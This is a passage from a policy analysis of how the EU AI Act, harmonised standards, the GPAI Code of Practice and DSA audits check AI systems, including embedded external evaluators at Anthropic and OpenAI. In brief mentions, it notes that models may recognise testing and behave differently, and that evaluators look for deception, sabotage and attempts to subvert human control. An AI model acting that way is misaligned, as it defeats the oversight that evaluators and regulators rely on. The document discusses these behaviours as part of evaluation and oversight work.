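The final text of Article 43(3) deals with both objections. It requires an assessment of the quality management system, with periodic audits, and keeps the rules on access to data and models and on further tests. A notified body checking the AI in a lift will therefore have to assess the company as well as the product.

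Jacobs and colleagues found a gap in the classification rules that still exists. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even in classes that medical-device law treats as dangerous. AI used as a safety component in such a device is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1), so the AI Act's requirements do not apply to it by that route.

The 2026 amendment also narrowed the product route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's procedure, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. To ease the shortage of assessors, the amendment lets notified bodies for other products assess the AI in those products before being designated under the AI Act,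 if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

### Writing the standards

In theory, harmonised standards would settle questions like the acceptable gap in the CV tool's shortlists, or at least define how to measure it. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. Its members come from companies, public bodies, universities and civil society.

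The committee missed its deadlines in 2025, and in October that year CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. If a draft passes the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, they can now publish it without a formal vote on the final text. This saves months, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject how the drafters handled the comments.

EN 18286, the first standard to emerge, had a formal vote after all. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue record from iTeh Standards, which sells the standard. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part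 of a broader suite. The rest of the suite was unfinished in December 2026.

The standard sets out how a provider in any sector should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. It covers the first of the three Annex VI checks. A provider that follows it will have procedures for examining bias, but the presumption of conformity does not cover whether its CV tool is acceptably unbiased. To judge that, the provider still has only the broad wording of the act.

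Another draft standard, prEN 18285, covers the assessment itself. VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also tests products, expects it to set out the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence needed for each requirement. If it does so in enough detail, it should give notified bodies a common benchmark, which DSA auditors did not have, and make two bodies assessing the same system more likely to reach the same conclusion.

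### Should providers assess themselves?

Jacobs and colleagues object that Annex VI requires only a one-time assessment and has no equivalent of the notified body's continuing surveillance. An AI system may change as it learns, or behave in ways that nobody could predict from a single inspection. It then matters how the company deals with problems, which becomes visible only over time. The provider must monitor its system after sale, but no outsider routinely checks that it does so. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which has a stake in the question because it vets the organisations that carry out outside assessments. They write in their own name, though, and their reading of Annex VI is plainly right.

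Other critics are more worried about who writes the standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the real rule-making would take place in standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) that how much unequal treatment to tolerate is a question of values, which technical expertise does not answer. They suggested that standards should instead require minimum testing and public reporting, so that the people affected can take part in the decision.

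*Bias Baked In* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. That is a reason to suspect corporate influence, although a headcount cannot show whose wording prevailed. The consumer organisation ANEC says its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The standards on data and accuracy will be the test of corporate influence, because a strict threshold there would cost companies more than a well-documented procedure does.

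The main argument for self-assessment is that EU product law has relied on it for decades. Manufacturers of many ordinary products sign their own declarations, and authorities inspect products on the market and punish false claims. Outside assessors are also scarce. If every hiring tool and exam-marking system needed a notified body, providers might wait a long time for one, and small companies would find the cost hardest to bear. According to the recitals to the 2026 regulation, member states were late in setting up their conformity assessment systems even with today's limited demand.

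Mökander and colleagues (2022), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-Market Monitoring*, interpreted the draft AI Act as a proposal for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, in which assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards work together. They were sympathetic to this approach, but called for verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts and for stronger safeguards around providers' internal checks of their own systems.

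The comparison with ordinary products is weaker for uses like hiring. A buyer may notice that a toaster overheats, but a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, and showing that a tool disadvantages women requires data on many applicants. Market surveillance that depends on complaints will miss much of this discrimination. Authorities can demand the provider's documentation without waiting for a complaint, so detecting it depends heavily on whether they have the staff to do so.

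The rules also treat missing standards inconsistently. If there is no harmonised standard for a biometric system, an outside assessment is compulsory, presumably because a company should not both interpret a vague requirement and certify that it has met it. Providers of hiring tools, such as CV screeners, assess their own systems whether or not a standard exists. If the standards on data and accuracy are still missing in December 2027, these providers will both interpret the requirements and certify that they have met them. The shortage of notified bodies is a practical reason for the difference, but it does not make the self-assessments more reliable.

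The Commission could correct this without new legislation by Parliament and the Council, because Article 43(6) empowers it to extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses. It must consider how well internal control has prevented or minimised risks, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Providers do not have to publish their self-assessments, so evidence on how well internal control works will have to come largely from the files that authorities request.

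## Checking general-purpose AI models

The Commission's power to extend outside assessment does not cover general-purpose models. Their providers have continuing duties instead, and the AI Office supervises them.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements, unless the model has systemic risk.

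Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing as one option, but Article 55 does not require it, so a provider can meet the evaluation requirement by doing its own testing.

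The AI Office can demand documents and information from a model's provider. If these are not enough to assess whether the provider complies, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider would not choose the evaluator, which would avoid a central weakness of DSA audits. But the AI Office decides whether to carry out an evaluation, and no model has to undergo one before release or at fixed intervals.

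Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers, although those with models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies that received them.

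### The Code of Practice as a procedure

Article 55 leaves open what counts as an adequate evaluation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document drafted by independent experts, gives a detailed answer in its safety and security chapter. A company that has signed the chapter follows these steps for a new model with systemic risk:

1. It writes a framework that sets out levels of risk, mostly defined by what a model can do, and the safeguards for each level. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.
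2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. It evaluates the model with state-of-the-art methods. Its testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a relevant attacker would. The Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.
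4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.
5. It sends the AI Office a Model Report with its reasons for going ahead, the evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
6. After release, it monitors the model and normally updates the report every six months if the model is among its most capable. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten.

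The AI Office receives the Model Report but does not approve the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The interim report does not include the evaluation results, so a model can be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

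The company also sets the limits its model must meet. Two companies could set different limits for the same biological risk, much as two platforms can define "timely" differently under the DSA, though the AI Office can compare their justifications. The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks".

### When outsiders must test the model

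Appendix 3.5 of the Code goes beyond Article 55 by requiring signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to their own. An evaluator counts as independent if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" and is otherwise free from the company's control in reaching its conclusions. The company still chooses the evaluator, but must explain its choice in the Model Report.

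There are two exceptions. One applies if "the model is a similarly safe or safer model" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise or know of any difference that would materially increase it. It must also find that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. A company releasing its most capable model yet will seldom meet these conditions, so the exception mainly helps smaller or cheaper models. The reference model can qualify without outside testing if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 and the company has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

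The other exception applies if signatories "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators" despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. They may then release the model without outside testing, provided that they take "the potential additional uncertainty" into account when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Some exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work. But qualified testers are likely to be scarcest for new kinds of risk, where a second opinion would be most useful.

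Testing a model is also different from auditing a company. An evaluator might find that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack without learning whether the company followed its own framework. The Code requires the company itself to check its adherence to that framework at least every 12 months. Commitment 8 calls for "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" about how the company manages risk, and lists third-party auditors among those who might provide it "if available", but it does not require a yearly audit like the DSA's. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and offers a checklist for assigning responsibilities.

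The Code has stronger rules on access after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Signatories normally cannot delay or block the publication of evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

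### What a signature is worth

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not listed. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

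The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But signing it brings no presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes in its questions and answers on standards as unique to harmonised standards. The Code states that "adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could find that a signatory had followed every step and still breached Article 55. Signatories do get a simpler way to show compliance, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

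Article 40 also allows the Commission to request harmonised standards for these models, but by October 2026 it had not done so. It wanted to test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. That seems sensible while testing methods change so quickly, because a presumption of conformity based on an outdated standard would protect companies when the AI Office needed to challenge them.

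### Reviews that laboratories have accepted voluntarily

The outside tests in Appendix 3.5 are part of the full assessment that a company must complete before release. During development, the Code allows lighter evaluations that need not involve outsiders. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that waiting until the full assessment to involve outsiders is too late for some of the worst risks. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and the danger may depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it benefits if laboratories accept the argument, but testing a finished model can't reveal how a company used earlier versions.

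Two laboratories have recently given outsiders earlier access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

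METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them, to withhold information that might help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

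METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A month before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and had only the authority that Anthropic let it keep. He quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The later review is some evidence that these ties do not prevent open disagreement, but he is right about authority, because METR depends on Anthropic's continued permission.

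OpenAI's version is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert human control. The team has the right to explain publicly the limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive,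 Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. A developer cannot end these audits when they become inconvenient, as it could with a voluntary review.

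### ChatGPT under both laws

OpenAI must undergo a yearly audit in the EU, but the audit covers ChatGPT as a service, not as a model. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land (2026). It was the first generative AI service to receive this status, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

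The extra duties start four months after designation, around the end of December 2026. The first audit covers the year after that, and the auditor's report is due around the end of December 2027. OpenAI then has up to three months to publish it, so it should be public by about the end of March 2028. The first platforms followed the same timetable. The Commission designated them in April 2023, and their audit reports appeared 19 months later, in November 2024. By the time ChatGPT's report appears, OpenAI will probably have replaced the model that was in use when the audit year began.

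The audit can examine the model as part of the service. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA cover risks from a service's algorithms and from the way people use it, including risks to elections, public health, public security and children. For example, the auditor could ask whether OpenAI had assessed the risk of ChatGPT giving harmful answers to a 14-year-old who asks how to lose weight quickly. It could request OpenAI's internal test results and put similar questions to ChatGPT. It could also ask whether OpenAI needed to do a separate risk assessment before switching to a new model. Auditors of other services avoided making that judgement.

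The audit does not cover the answers of another company's diet app that uses the same model through OpenAI's programming interface, or models that OpenAI uses only internally. Protecting a model against theft is also not in itself a DSA duty. In July 2026 Apollo Research assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including pre-release versions, for strategic deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. A DSA auditor might ask for such results if they bear on ChatGPT's risks to its users, but the AI Office, not the auditor, has to judge whether OpenAI evaluated the model well enough for Article 55.

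The AI Office may rely on the DSA for part of this work. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, which is not binding, a provider whose model is embedded in a very large platform or search engine should be presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties on systemic risk, because the DSA already requires it to manage such risks. The presumption ends if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Loss of control over a model inside OpenAI, before any ChatGPT user has access to it, looks like such a risk.
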